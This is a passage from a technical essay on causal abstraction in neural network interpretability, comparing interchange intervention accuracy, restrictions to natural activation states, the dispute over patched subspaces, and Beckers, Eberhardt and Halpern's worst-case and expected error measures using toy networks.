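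Finally, many tests swap one variable at a time, so they can miss failures that occur only when several are swapped together. Suppose a network is given two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One part records whether the first pair matches, and another does the same for the second. The network also keeps a copy of its input and reverses its answer if both parts disagree with the copy. Every single swap succeeds because it creates at most one disagreement, but swapping both parts can create two, and the network then gives the wrong answer.

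Asiaee includes joint swaps by drawing a random *mask*, which selects each high-level coordinate for swapping with probability p. At p = 0.1, most swaps replace few coordinates, while at p = 0.5 they replace half on average. Asiaee treats changing p as changing the claim being tested, not just the way it is tested.

### When a perfect score amounts to constructive abstraction

Geiger and colleagues work through the same task with three shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has a variable Y₁ for whether the first pair matches, Y₂ for whether the second does, and an output that compares them. The researchers set the network's weights by hand so that it would follow this algorithm. Four units in its first hidden layer stand for Y₁, and the other four stand for Y₂.

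The activations get their meaning from running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. If the first four units are in some state on an input for which Y₁ is True, then that state means True. The map is undefined for states that no input produces.

Their definitions, together with this example, give the conditions under which perfect agreement on swaps amounts to constructive abstraction:

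- The parts do not overlap, and the network's inputs line up with the algorithm's.
- If two inputs put a part in the same state, the algorithm gives the matching variable the same value on both.
- The test covers every input and every swap, including joint swaps that take different variables from different sources.
- After each intervention, the complete translated state matches the algorithm's state.

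The second condition fails if a part carries too little information. A unit that records only whether a + b is odd is in the same state for sums of 0 and 2, so it cannot stand for S. Geiger and colleagues say that the abstraction relation then does not hold for the alignment.

The third condition requires many checks even in a small example. With one of three shapes in each of four positions, there are 81 inputs. That gives 81², or 6,561, combinations of a base and one source, and 81³, or 531,441, combinations of a base and two sources, one for Y₁ and one for Y₂. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the match for this network.

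Ordinary IIA compares only outputs, so it does not check the fourth condition. That makes no difference here, because Y₁ and Y₂ come from the same layer and do not affect each other. When a researcher swaps the part for Y₁, it takes on a natural state whose meaning is already known, and the part for Y₂ stays as it was on the base input, so only the output remains to be checked. If one variable feeds into another, as S feeds into D in the doubling example, agreement on outputs is no longer enough. Swapping the first part may even push the second into a state that no input produces. The map assigns no value to that state, and Geiger and colleagues then count the equation as false.

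A score of 100% amounts to constructive abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' sense if it covers every swap, whether single or joint, the value maps exist, and the variables between input and output do not influence one another. Under this definition, the state map may be undefined in places. The toy pair satisfies this definition but not Beckers and Halpern's.

For networks that fall short of a perfect match, Geiger and colleagues define an *approximate transformation*. It keeps the state map τ and the intervention map ω and adds three choices:

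- a function that compares two high-level states and returns a number,
- a probability distribution over the low-level interventions that have a translation, and
- a statistic, such as the average, that summarises the results.

For each intervention i drawn from the distribution, we compare τ(L(i)) with H(ω(i)), the states at the end of the two routes around the square. The statistic combines these comparisons into a single number, and a researcher can call the abstraction η-approximate if that number meets a chosen cutoff η. IIA is the special case in which each comparison returns 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average.

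They also give an example with graded errors. The low-level model adds any two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the state map rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 14 + 13 = 27, adding and then rounding gives 20, and so does rounding and then adding. For 17 + 15 = 32, adding first gives 30, but rounding first gives 20. The two results differ by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. A score that counts only exact matches would be 55% and would not show how large the errors are.

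Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the three choices open. They suggest that some input domains may need a perfectly faithful interpretation for safety reasons, while faithfulness matters less in others.

### The toy pair and the score for doing nothing

When both hidden units of the toy network stand for S, interchange interventions keep the units equal, so the network returns the source's a + b plus the base's c, as the algorithm does. The two outputs agree on all 64 base-source pairs, so IIA is 100%.

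The two units have nine joint settings, since each can be 0, 1 or 2. The 64 swaps use only three of them, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). In the other six, the algorithm does not describe the network correctly. Stanford AI Lab researchers write that agreement on all inputs shows that the hidden state plays the same causal role in the network as the variable does in the algorithm. For the toy network, this is true only when h1 and h2 are equal.

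A distributed swap along the direction in which h1 and h2 rise together is sufficient by itself for an IIA of 100%. The check depends on the perpendicular direction, the difference between h1 and h2. That difference is zero on every input, so copying it from one run to another changes nothing.

A narrower alignment would expose the mismatch. If the researcher copies h1 alone, h2 keeps its value from the base, and the two units often differ. The table gives the score for each choice of part, with separate scores for pairs where the base and the source have the same value of S and pairs where their values differ.

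| Part copied | Agreement when S is the same (24 pairs) | Agreement when S differs (40 pairs) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 24 | 0 | 37.5% |
| h1 only | 24 | 0 | 37.5% |
| h2 only | 24 | 16 | 62.5% |
| h1 and h2 | 24 | 40 | 100% |

The first row gives the baseline score of 37.5%, which a researcher gets by doing nothing to the network, because the algorithm's output should not change in 24 of the 64 pairs. Two of the eight inputs give S = 0, four give S = 1 and two give S = 2, so 2² + 4² + 2² = 24 pairs have equal values of S.

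Copying h1 alone scores no better than doing nothing, although the network adds h1's value to c. Copying h2 alone scores 62.5%, although the network uses h2 only as a check. When h2 differs from h1, the network's output changes by one, which happens to be the change the algorithm requires in 16 cases. A researcher who tested single units and kept the one with the higher IIA would wrongly choose h2.

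One can correct for the floor by measuring how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the result covers:

corrected score = (IIA − floor) ÷ (1 − floor).

If doing nothing scores 37.5%, a raw IIA of 80% is (80 − 37.5) ÷ (100 − 37.5), or 68%, of the way from that floor to perfect agreement. On the same scale, the 62.5% for h2 becomes 40%.

The floor varies with the task and with how the researcher chooses the pairs. In the task with three shapes, two randomly drawn shapes match one time in three. The base and the source therefore agree on Y₁ with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, so a network that solves the task scores 56% on single swaps even when no swap is made. With 100 possible objects, random pairs would almost never match, and the same network would score 98% without a swap. If the researcher uses only pairs for which the swap changes the right answer, the floor is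 zero.

Chang and colleagues run the version with 100 objects and report two scores for each variable. *Sensitivity* is the IIA on pairs that change the variable, and *invariance* is the IIA on pairs that leave it fixed. In this version, an intervention that does nothing would score 0% on sensitivity and 100% on invariance, at least if the network always answers correctly.

### Scores in recent work

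Results on language models also depend on how well the model does the task. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a version of DAS to Alpaca and tested the hypothesis that it checks a number against a left and a right boundary. The highest IIA over all positions and layers was 0.86. On a set of 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA fell significantly but stayed far above its accuracy on them, which was zero. A part of the model can evidently carry a variable in a usable form even when the final answer is wrong.

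In 2026, Chang and colleagues trained DAS on three tasks as a benchmark for their own method, which uses less compute. They averaged the scores over several runs.

| Task | Network | Variables | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two pairs of objects alike? | feed-forward, three hidden layers of 16 units | whether each pair matches | 0.997 |
| Adding two 4-bit numbers | recurrent, 16 hidden units | the three internal carry bits | 0.991 |
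| Multiple-choice questions | Gemma-2-2B, a language model | position of the right answer | 0.922 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Gemma-2-2B | symbol of the right answer | 0.870 |

For the first task, average sensitivity was 0.994, so the high score does not come from pairs on which nothing had to change. In the second task, the score depended heavily on which part of the network was swapped. When Chang and colleagues used their own method to swap blocks of whole units instead of learned directions, IIA was 0.767 to 0.792 for the same network and algorithm. They use IIA to rank methods and set no pass mark. They think a high score supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

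In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closer to a threshold. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and used DAS to look for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. They also tested weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. They swapped a subspace of at most 16 dimensions in the activations at the last token of the question. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

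On the three cyclic tasks, IIA just before the feed-forward block in layer 18 was above 95% for both the starting point and the number to add, and Feucht and colleagues say that these variables can be "causally isolated" there. Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the result reached 100% after layer 18. They infer that this layer combines the two inputs. The fall is also good evidence that the test can fail. If the starting months are random, making no intervention would score about 8% (one in twelve), so the later score for the starting month is not far above that baseline.

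The same researchers accept much lower figures in a harder test, copying between different tasks. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months should make the model answer February, the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. Across the three cyclic tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Copying from months into addition produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues treat both results as support for a shared addition mechanism. The lower standard is reasonable because a model that simply continued with its own question would seldom give the predicted answer, and would almost never answer a question about months with a sum of 14.

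*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looks for the carry digit in two checkpoints of a language model, labelled SFT and Full, as the model writes out the addition of four-digit numbers. The researchers built each pair of problems so that the carry into the tens or hundreds column differed and the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. They counted a swap as a success only if the model then generated exactly that answer, so a model that adds correctly scores zero if the swap has no effect. On held-out problems, the best intervention they found scored 1.6% for SFT and 12.5% for Full, and they conclude that neither transfers reliably.

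## Whether the tested interventions may be restricted

Whether the algorithm describes the toy network depends on whether a researcher may leave out the settings in which h1 and h2 differ.

### The case for leaving interventions out

Few high-level models would hold under every possible low-level intervention. A high-level model groups low-level states together, and some intervention can usually separate them, as bribing a single voter does in the election example. Rubenstein and colleagues need a restriction even to describe a process by the point where it settles. In their example, several quantities are updated in steps, each new value being a weighted sum of the current values plus a disturbance that stays constant over time. The high-level model records only the values at which the quantities settle. This transformation is exact if every intervention holds a quantity at one value for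 all time, whereas an intervention that switched a quantity back and forth forever would leave no settled value to record.

Other low-level settings would realise a high-level one in theory but almost never occur in practice. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern consider setting the temperature of a room to 70°F. Temperature depends on the average kinetic energy of the particles, so superheating one corner and freezing the rest could in principle give the right average. People who turn up the heating don't intend this, and what we know about rooms at 70°F would not hold in such a room. Beckers and his co-authors think that excluding rare cases like this is often the whole point of an abstraction. They can also justify the exclusion by how heaters work, since a fan that circulates the air makes an even temperature far more likely.

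A neural network never enters most of its possible states. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a very small network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units take the values g1 = x, g2 = 0 and g3 = x, and its output is 2·g2 + g3, which equals x. The units could in principle take any three values, but every input puts them on the line (x, 0, x). In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that to learn how a network computes, one should study variation among the states its inputs produce.

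These points suggest that states which never occur in use cannot count against a claim about what a network does in use. On this view, the algorithm correctly describes the toy network.

### What a restriction costs

Each additional intervention allowed is another test that the high-level model can fail. The toy pair has nine joint settings of the hidden units and eight inputs, which gives 72 comparisons. The network and the algorithm agree in the 24 comparisons where h1 equals h2 and disagree in the other 48. Restricting the test to natural states removes exactly the 48 comparisons that fail.

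Restricting the interventions also makes rival descriptions harder to tell apart. The model that records whether h2 matches h1 agrees with the network in all 72 comparisons, but the plain algorithm also agrees on all 24 that remain after the restriction. The difference between the two matters for a constitution claim because an account of the mechanism should include every working part. The output equation compares h1 with h2 on every run, but natural runs don't reveal this because the comparison always has the same result.

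Makelov and colleagues call a direction in a network's activations *dormant* if copying its value from one input to another hardly changes the output, although some other value would change it substantially. The difference between h1 and h2 is a dormant direction. But a dormant direction may not stay dormant if someone modifies the network.

Fact editing provides some evidence of this. ROME changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer so that a language model gives a false answer, such as a wrong location for the Eiffel Tower. Earlier researchers had found that it works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated each ROME edit to GPT2-XL with an intervention on a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of each direction that the original output weights map to zero, the score for producing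 the false answer fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of it. They conclude that an edit can work by opening a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Tests on the natural states of the unedited model would not have shown this.

Interventions that rescale activations can also take a network far from its usual states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15. If somebody steers a deployed model this way, those states become part of its ordinary use. Fine-tuning changes the weights and could also open dormant pathways, but the results on fact editing do not show that it does.

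### Swaps do not keep a network in natural states

Interchange interventions copy values from real runs, but they can still put a network in a state that no input produces. In the copying network, copying g3 from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives the hidden units the values (1, 0, 5), which no input gives them. This is a counterexample to Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay among the states that inputs produce "by construction".

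Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of individual coordinates between natural states will produce a state outside the natural set, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. Suppose instead that the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its top point gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc.

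In the toy pair, h1 and h2 can be swapped together as one part, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2, while c is 0 or 1. All six combinations occur on some input, so the joint swap only gives the output equation combinations that also occur in normal running. Swapping h1 alone can produce combinations that never occur in normal running, because each value of h1 normally occurs with only one value of h2.

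Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained models for three common methods:

- adding the average difference between two classes of activations,
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and
- swapping subspaces with the version of DAS that *Interpretability at Scale* applied to Alpaca.

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with the activations after each intervention, using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than when natural activations were compared with one another. They do not infer from this that the methods or their results are wrong.

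A researcher also could not require the whole network to remain in a natural state. If the input units count as part of that state, a deterministic network has only one natural state for each input, so the only interventions allowed would be those that change nothing. A more reasonable requirement is that the values later parts of the network receive form a combination that some input produces. Even this is hard to meet in a large model, where many parts receive the same activations and vary together.

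### The dispute over patched subspaces

Makelov and colleagues argue that a swap can produce the right output by a route the network does not normally use. In the copying network, g1 has no effect on the output, g2 is dormant and g3 carries the number. Swapping g3 works, as expected, but so does a distributed swap along the direction halfway between g1 and g2. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, this distributed swap changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The two runs differ along this direction only because g1 differs, but the swap also changes g2, which has a nonzero output weight.

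They tested whether this happens in a real language model, using GPT-2 Small and the indirect object identification task. The two sentences in each pair differed only in which name came first, and a successful swap would make the model prefer the repeated name to the correct one. They used DAS to learn one direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8, which earlier work on the circuit had found unimportant. They learned another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences.

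Their main measure was the average percentage fall in the model's log-odds for the correct name. A fall of more than 100% means the swap reversed the model's preference on average.

| Part swapped | Fall in log-odds | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the component the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
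| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the component that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly increases the model's confidence in the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. A successful swap along a learned direction in such a layer is therefore poor evidence about what the layer learned.

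Wu and colleagues accept most of these results but reject the word "illusion". They point out that the swap in the feed-forward layer reversed only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% right on the task, and they count this as a failure to find anything. The log-odds measure can also exaggerate the swap's effect. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half but the answer stays the same. In their own replication, IIA for name order was 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward layer.

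The two groups therefore agree about where GPT-2 stores the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the log-odds by half is important even if it rarely reverses an answer by itself. This is reasonable when looking for partial contributions, but a researcher who relied on IIA would not have mistaken this direction for the network's representation of name order.

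IIA gave less protection in a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues tried to change which fact GPT2-XL recalled. Swaps along learned directions often succeeded, although swapping the whole feed-forward layer had a negligible effect. Wu and colleagues object to the design because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. The test therefore puts almost no constraint on the high-level model, since one that always returns the source's answer would fit the result perfectly. Testing so few interventions weakens the experiment as evidence against DAS.

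Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to g3 in the copying network, which both sides accept as the unit that carries the number. The direction of g3, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output weights map to zero, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output. When the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, they calculate that a swap along the second component gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject g3 too.

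This result depends on leaving the second component at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues specify swapping the subspace that this component spans, which requires rescaling the component to length one. The hidden units then become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so g3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the component that the output weights read lies along the same line in both cases. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output, but it is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the output weights of the feed-forward layer read up to 768 dimensions.

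The disagreement is partly about which interventions are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe the copying network in rotated coordinates where the "misleading" direction carries the number. They also consider that GPT-2's feed-forward layer may have two subspaces that both represent name order but normally cancel out. Swapping the whole layer could never separate them, just as swapping h1 and h2 together never makes those units differ. They think this is less likely, partly because the effect persists with random weights and partly because, by their argument, such subspaces should exist in every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a circuit. It would be surprising if all of these layers took part in the computation.

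### When an unnatural state does harm

Whether it matters that a swap leaves the natural states depends on the claim the swap is meant to support. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless to a claim about a computation if it does not change the computation's result. After the misleading swap, the copying network's hidden units are at (3, 2, 1), while a natural run on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). The difference, (−2, 2, −4), changes the output by 2·2 − 4 = 0. The departure is therefore harmless if the claim is only that the hidden layer passes the number on, but not if the claim is about which unit carries it, and constitution claims are about particular parts.

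In another of their examples, an intervention gives the expected answer by activating a unit that is normally silent. Four values, x₁ to x₄, feed into three ReLU units:

r₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5), r₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5), r₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

The network answers "A" if r₁ + r₂ + r₃ is positive. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit r₃ is zero in all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first class B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where r₁ and r₂ are zero and r₃ is 0.5. The network answers "A", as the researcher expected, but only because of r₃, which never contributes to that answer in the natural states.

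Grant and colleagues suggest moving such a state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. Here that gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units are zero, and the network no longer answers "A". They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural states. However, no input produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) either. It is the average of the two class A states, and a mixture of natural states is not necessarily natural, so this check is not decisive.

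An intervention can also look safe in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third possible output, "C", and a context value that favours it. After the intervention, the network outputs "A" if the context value is below 0.75 and "C" if it is above. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 produces "C". Catching every such problem would require testing all contexts, which they consider infeasible.

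They reduced the departures by adding a penalty to the search for an alignment. The penalty pulls each swapped activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In the experiment with Alpaca, small penalties reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they compared ordinary DAS with a variant trained on the penalty alone. The earth mover's distance was 0.032 for DAS and 0.007 for the variant, but IIA was above 0.99 for both, so it did not reveal that the DAS activations were much less natural.

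Grant and colleagues trained alignments on one cluster of classes and tested them on another. Alignments that had produced less natural activations in training tended to transfer worse, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes. The evidence comes from a small artificial task, and they caution that reducing the distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways are inactive. Still, the result is a reason to report the distance alongside IIA.

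### What makes a restriction principled

A researcher should be able to derive the restriction from the conditions her claim covers and state it before she sees the results. She should also be willing to keep it if the excluded interventions would have supported her claim. The restriction on the heated room meets this standard because it is based on how heaters distribute warmth, not on which predictions succeed. The restriction that rescues the energy model meets it only for someone who always sets velocity, height and mass together.

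The same set of interventions can be justified for one claim and not for another. If a researcher says in advance that she wants to predict the toy network's outputs, with its weights unchanged, when h1 and h2 both take their values from another of the eight inputs, she may restrict her tests to joint swaps, and the algorithm passes. Suppose instead that she first claims that h1 alone holds the running total, finds that swapping it does no better than doing nothing, and only then decides that h1 and h2 must always be swapped together. The remaining tests are the same joint swaps, but they don't support her original claim about h1. They support only a claim about the pair of units, in states where the two are equal.

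If she claims that the network's mechanism is an addition and nothing else, even announcing the restriction in advance is not enough, because the restriction excludes the only tests that could reveal the check. It is also not enough if she expects the algorithm to describe the network after someone edits its weights or steers its activations. She would have to include in her tests the states those changes can produce, or repeat the tests on the modified network.

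## Worst-case and expected error: Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern

A researcher can keep unnatural settings among the allowed interventions and measure the largest error they cause, or the average error if they are rare. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* provides measures of both kinds. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern think that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, so a definition that requires perfect agreement would rule out most of them.

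### The largest error

All their measures start from a distance d between two states of a model, where d is zero only if the states are identical. For numerical variables, d could be the square root of a weighted sum of squared differences, with larger weights for the variables that matter more to the researcher. The researcher must choose d before the error has any meaning.

The simplest measure compares two models, M₁ and M₂, that have the same variables and allowed interventions and differ only in their equations:

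d_max(M₁, M₂) = max over i and u of d( M₁(u, i), M₂(u, i) ).

The worst-case error is the largest distance between the states that the two models reach under the same intervention i in the same context u. If it is at most α, the two models' predictions are always within α of each other.

One existing measure for comparing causal models, the structural Hamming distance, counts the pairs of variables for which two causal graphs disagree about an arrow. Another, Peters and Bühlmann's structural intervention distance, counts the pairs for which the two models give different distributions for one variable after an intervention on the other. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern object that this second measure covers only interventions on single variables, although sometimes two models can be told apart only by intervening on several. It also records whether two distributions differ, but not by how much.

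For models at two levels, the distance has to be between high-level states, because the state map can translate upwards but not back. Write e(u, i) for the gap between the two routes around the square:

e(u, i) = d( τ( L(u, i) ), H( τ_U(u), ω(i) ) ).

Here τ_U matches each low-level context with a high-level one. The error of the abstraction is

d_τ(L, H) = min over τ_U of max over i and u of e(u, i),

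the largest gap over all allowed interventions and contexts, for the matching of contexts that makes this largest gap smallest. The high-level model is a *τ-α approximate abstraction* of the low-level one if the error is at most α.

Their running example is El Niño. The low-level model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a grid over the equatorial Pacific, and the winds affect the temperatures. Chalupka and colleagues had used such data to learn a high-level model with one variable C for the wind and one variable E for the temperature, where one value of E corresponds to El Niño. The gap for a given wind pattern is the difference between two values of E. The first comes from computing the temperatures in the low-level model and translating them into a value of E. The second comes from translating the wind pattern into a value of C and computing E from it in the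 high-level model. The error is the largest gap across all wind patterns and contexts. The definition uses only the models' predictions, so it applies even though nobody can set the winds over the Pacific.

When α is 0, the definition reduces to Beckers and Halpern's exact τ-abstraction. The error is 0 if and only if every gap is 0 for some matching of contexts. Since only identical states are at distance 0, this means that under that matching the two routes end in the same state for every allowed intervention and context.

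Taking the minimum over matchings can give an error of 0 even when two models disagree in every context. Suppose two models each have a single binary variable X and a single binary input U, with X = U in the first and X = 1 − U in the second. They always disagree in the same context, so d_max is 1. But if τ_U swaps the two contexts, the gap is 0 everywhere. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* states that the two measures agree for models with the same variables, though this is true only if each context must be matched with itself.

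### Averaging over contexts and over realisations

Suppose one abstraction is off by 1 in each of ten equally likely contexts, while another is exact in nine of them and off by 10 in the tenth. The worst-case error is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, but on average both are off by 1. If the contexts have probabilities P(u), one can average over them:

min over τ_U of max over i of Σ_u P(u) · e(u, i).

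The matching τ_U must now also map the low-level distribution over contexts to the high-level one. The measure still takes the maximum over interventions, so the result is the average error for the worst intervention.

Someone who cares only about serious errors can instead count how often they occur:

max over i of P( e(u, i) ≥ β ).

With β = 5, this measure is 0 for the first abstraction in the example and 10% for the second. Beckers and his co-authors write it out for two models with the same variables and say the two-level version is analogous.

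Neither formula reduces the influence of a rare low-level intervention, because the maximum picks out the worst one however unlikely it is. For this purpose they introduce an *intervention distribution*. It gives the probability P(i | j) that the low-level intervention i is how the high-level intervention j gets carried out, such as how likely a heater is to warm a room evenly. The error then becomes

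min over τ_U of max over j of Σ_u P(u) Σ_i P(i | j) · e(u, i).

For each high-level intervention, this measure averages the high-level model's error over contexts and over all the ways of realising that intervention. It then takes the largest of these averages, so small errors on some interventions can't offset a large error on another.

By definition, P(i | j) is positive exactly when i translates into j, so an unlikely realisation of j can have a tiny probability but not zero. To count only natural states, a researcher must remove the other interventions from the allowed set, and this restriction needs its own justification.

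The choice of probabilities is left open. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) draws each low-level value from its observed distribution given the high-level value. When this method sets several variables at once, it draws them independently, so it can still combine values that never occur together. The experiments in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* instead sample from all the low-level states that translate into the chosen high-level value, including states the system would not otherwise reach. To allow for uncertainty about P(u), *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) aggregates the error over a chosen set of environments (distributions over contexts) as well as over interventions.

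### Scoring the toy pair

In the toy pair, the allowed interventions are the nine joint settings of h1 and h2. Setting h1 to p and h2 to q translates into setting S to p, because the state map takes the value of S from h1. Each of the three values of S has three realisations, of which one is natural. For instance, setting S to 1 can mean setting the hidden units to (1, 0), (1, 1) or (1, 2), but only (1, 1) occurs on any input.

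The intervention fixes S, so S is the same on both routes and only the output can differ. The distance is the absolute difference in O, and each input is matched with itself, since both models receive the same a, b and c. The distance is 0 when the units are equal. When they differ, the network returns p + 1 − c instead of p + c, so the distance is |1 − 2c|, which is 1 whether c is 0 or 1.

| Measure | Error |
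|---|---|
| Largest gap over all settings and inputs | 1 |
| Average over inputs, for the worst setting | 1 |
| Average over inputs and realisations of S, all realisations equally likely | 2/3 |
| The same, if a share λ of the realisations is unnatural | λ |
| Natural states only | 0 |

Averaging over realisations lowers the error, but averaging over inputs does not, because an unnatural setting gives the wrong output on every input. If the intervention distribution makes the units differ one time in a hundred, the error is 0.01. If λ varies with the value of S, the error is the largest λ. For example, if the units differ in 10% of the realisations of S = 0 and S = 1 but in 40% of the realisations of S = 2, the error is 0.4, even if S is rarely set to 2.

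The models and the distance are the same in every row, so an error of 0.01 or 2/3 reflects the intervention distribution as much as the network. Drawing the units' values from their observed distribution gives an error of 0, because the units are always equal when the network runs normally. Drawing them uniformly from all the combinations that translate into the chosen value of S gives 2/3.

These numbers can be compared with those for a worse algorithm, O = S, which ignores c. If c is a fair coin, half the time this algorithm is off by 1, whether or not the hidden units are equal, so its expected error is 1/2 for every λ. Its worst-case error is 1, the same as for the correct sum. When all realisations are equally likely, it has a lower expected error than the correct sum, 1/2 against 2/3, although it gives the wrong answer on half of all ordinary inputs. The correct sum has the smaller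 expected error only if λ is below 1/2.

The scores also depend on matching each input with itself. The definitions allow any matching that preserves the probabilities, and if all eight inputs are equally likely, one such matching flips c. The algorithm then agrees with the network whenever the units differ and disagrees whenever they are equal. With all realisations equally likely, this lowers the expected error from 2/3 to 1/3. This matching would be a strange way to defend the algorithm, since it pairs the network's run on one input with the algorithm's run on another. No matching lowers the worst-case error, because for each input either the equal settings or the unequal ones fail. If c were biased while a and b stayed fair, flipping c would not preserve the probabilities, so the definitions would exclude it.

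Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern define a τ-abstraction for probabilistic models by requiring both routes to give the same distribution, and they state that this holds exactly when the error averaged over contexts is 0. An error of 0 does imply equal distributions, but the converse fails for the toy pair with a fair coin. Both routes then give the same distribution for every setting of the units. Yet if a matching flips c on a share f of the inputs, the average error is f for equal settings and 1 − f for unequal ones, so the larger of the two is at least 1/2. Their average error is therefore a stricter test than comparing distributions, and it detects the toy network's check, which is missed by an exact transformation with a fair coin.

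### Interchange intervention accuracy as an expected error

An IIA score can be read as one of these averages. The base input is the context, and the source input selects the intervention. Let P(v) be the share of sources on which the algorithm's variable V has the value v, and let P(x | v) be the share of those sources that put the aligned part of the network in state x. Define the gap e as 1 if the two outputs differ after the swap and 0 if they agree. If the researcher tests all combinations of base and source, then

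1 − IIA = Σ_v P(v) Σ_u P(u) Σ_x P(x | v) · e(u, part ← x).

The two inner sums are the expected error of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, with P(x | v) as the intervention distribution. The outer sum in IIA averages over high-level interventions, whereas they take the maximum. With everything else the same, 1 − IIA is therefore never larger than their error, and it is often smaller.

The toy pair shows the difference. If a researcher copies h1 alone, the output is wrong whenever the base and the source have different values of S.

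| Value of S on the source | Share of sources | Share of bases with a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The weighted average error is 5/8, which agrees with the IIA for this swap (1 − 5/8 = 37.5%), and the maximum error is 3/4. The difference can be far greater. If V takes some value on only 1% of the sources and every swap from those sources fails, IIA can still be 99%, while the error for that high-level intervention is 1.

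Geiger and colleagues note that Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern take a maximum. Reporting IIA as a single percentage requires several choices that the general definitions leave open.

The *distance* is 0 or 1 and depends only on the output, which is similar to giving every other variable a weight of zero. Two different high-level states can then be at distance 0, so an error of 0 no longer guarantees a τ-abstraction. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* tested measures on six pairs of models with planted faults that do not show up when the models run normally. IIA detected two of the six. The paper's own measure, an expected error that also counts the effects of disturbing variables the explanation leaves out, detected all six, but it missed two without those disturbances. IIA's failures therefore have more than one cause, since output-only comparison does not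 explain why it missed faults that only the extra disturbances reveal.

The score averages over bases, sources and values of V together. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) objects that such a global score does not show how failures are distributed over the inputs. It looks instead for subsets of inputs within which swaps succeed in both directions. The same issue arises with circuits. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searches for the inputs on which three published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification, diverge most from the full model. It reports harmless-looking inputs on which the circuits did badly and recommends reporting worst-case performance alongside the average. However, a worst case is harder to estimate from a sample, which is one reason *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics* gives for preferring an expectation.

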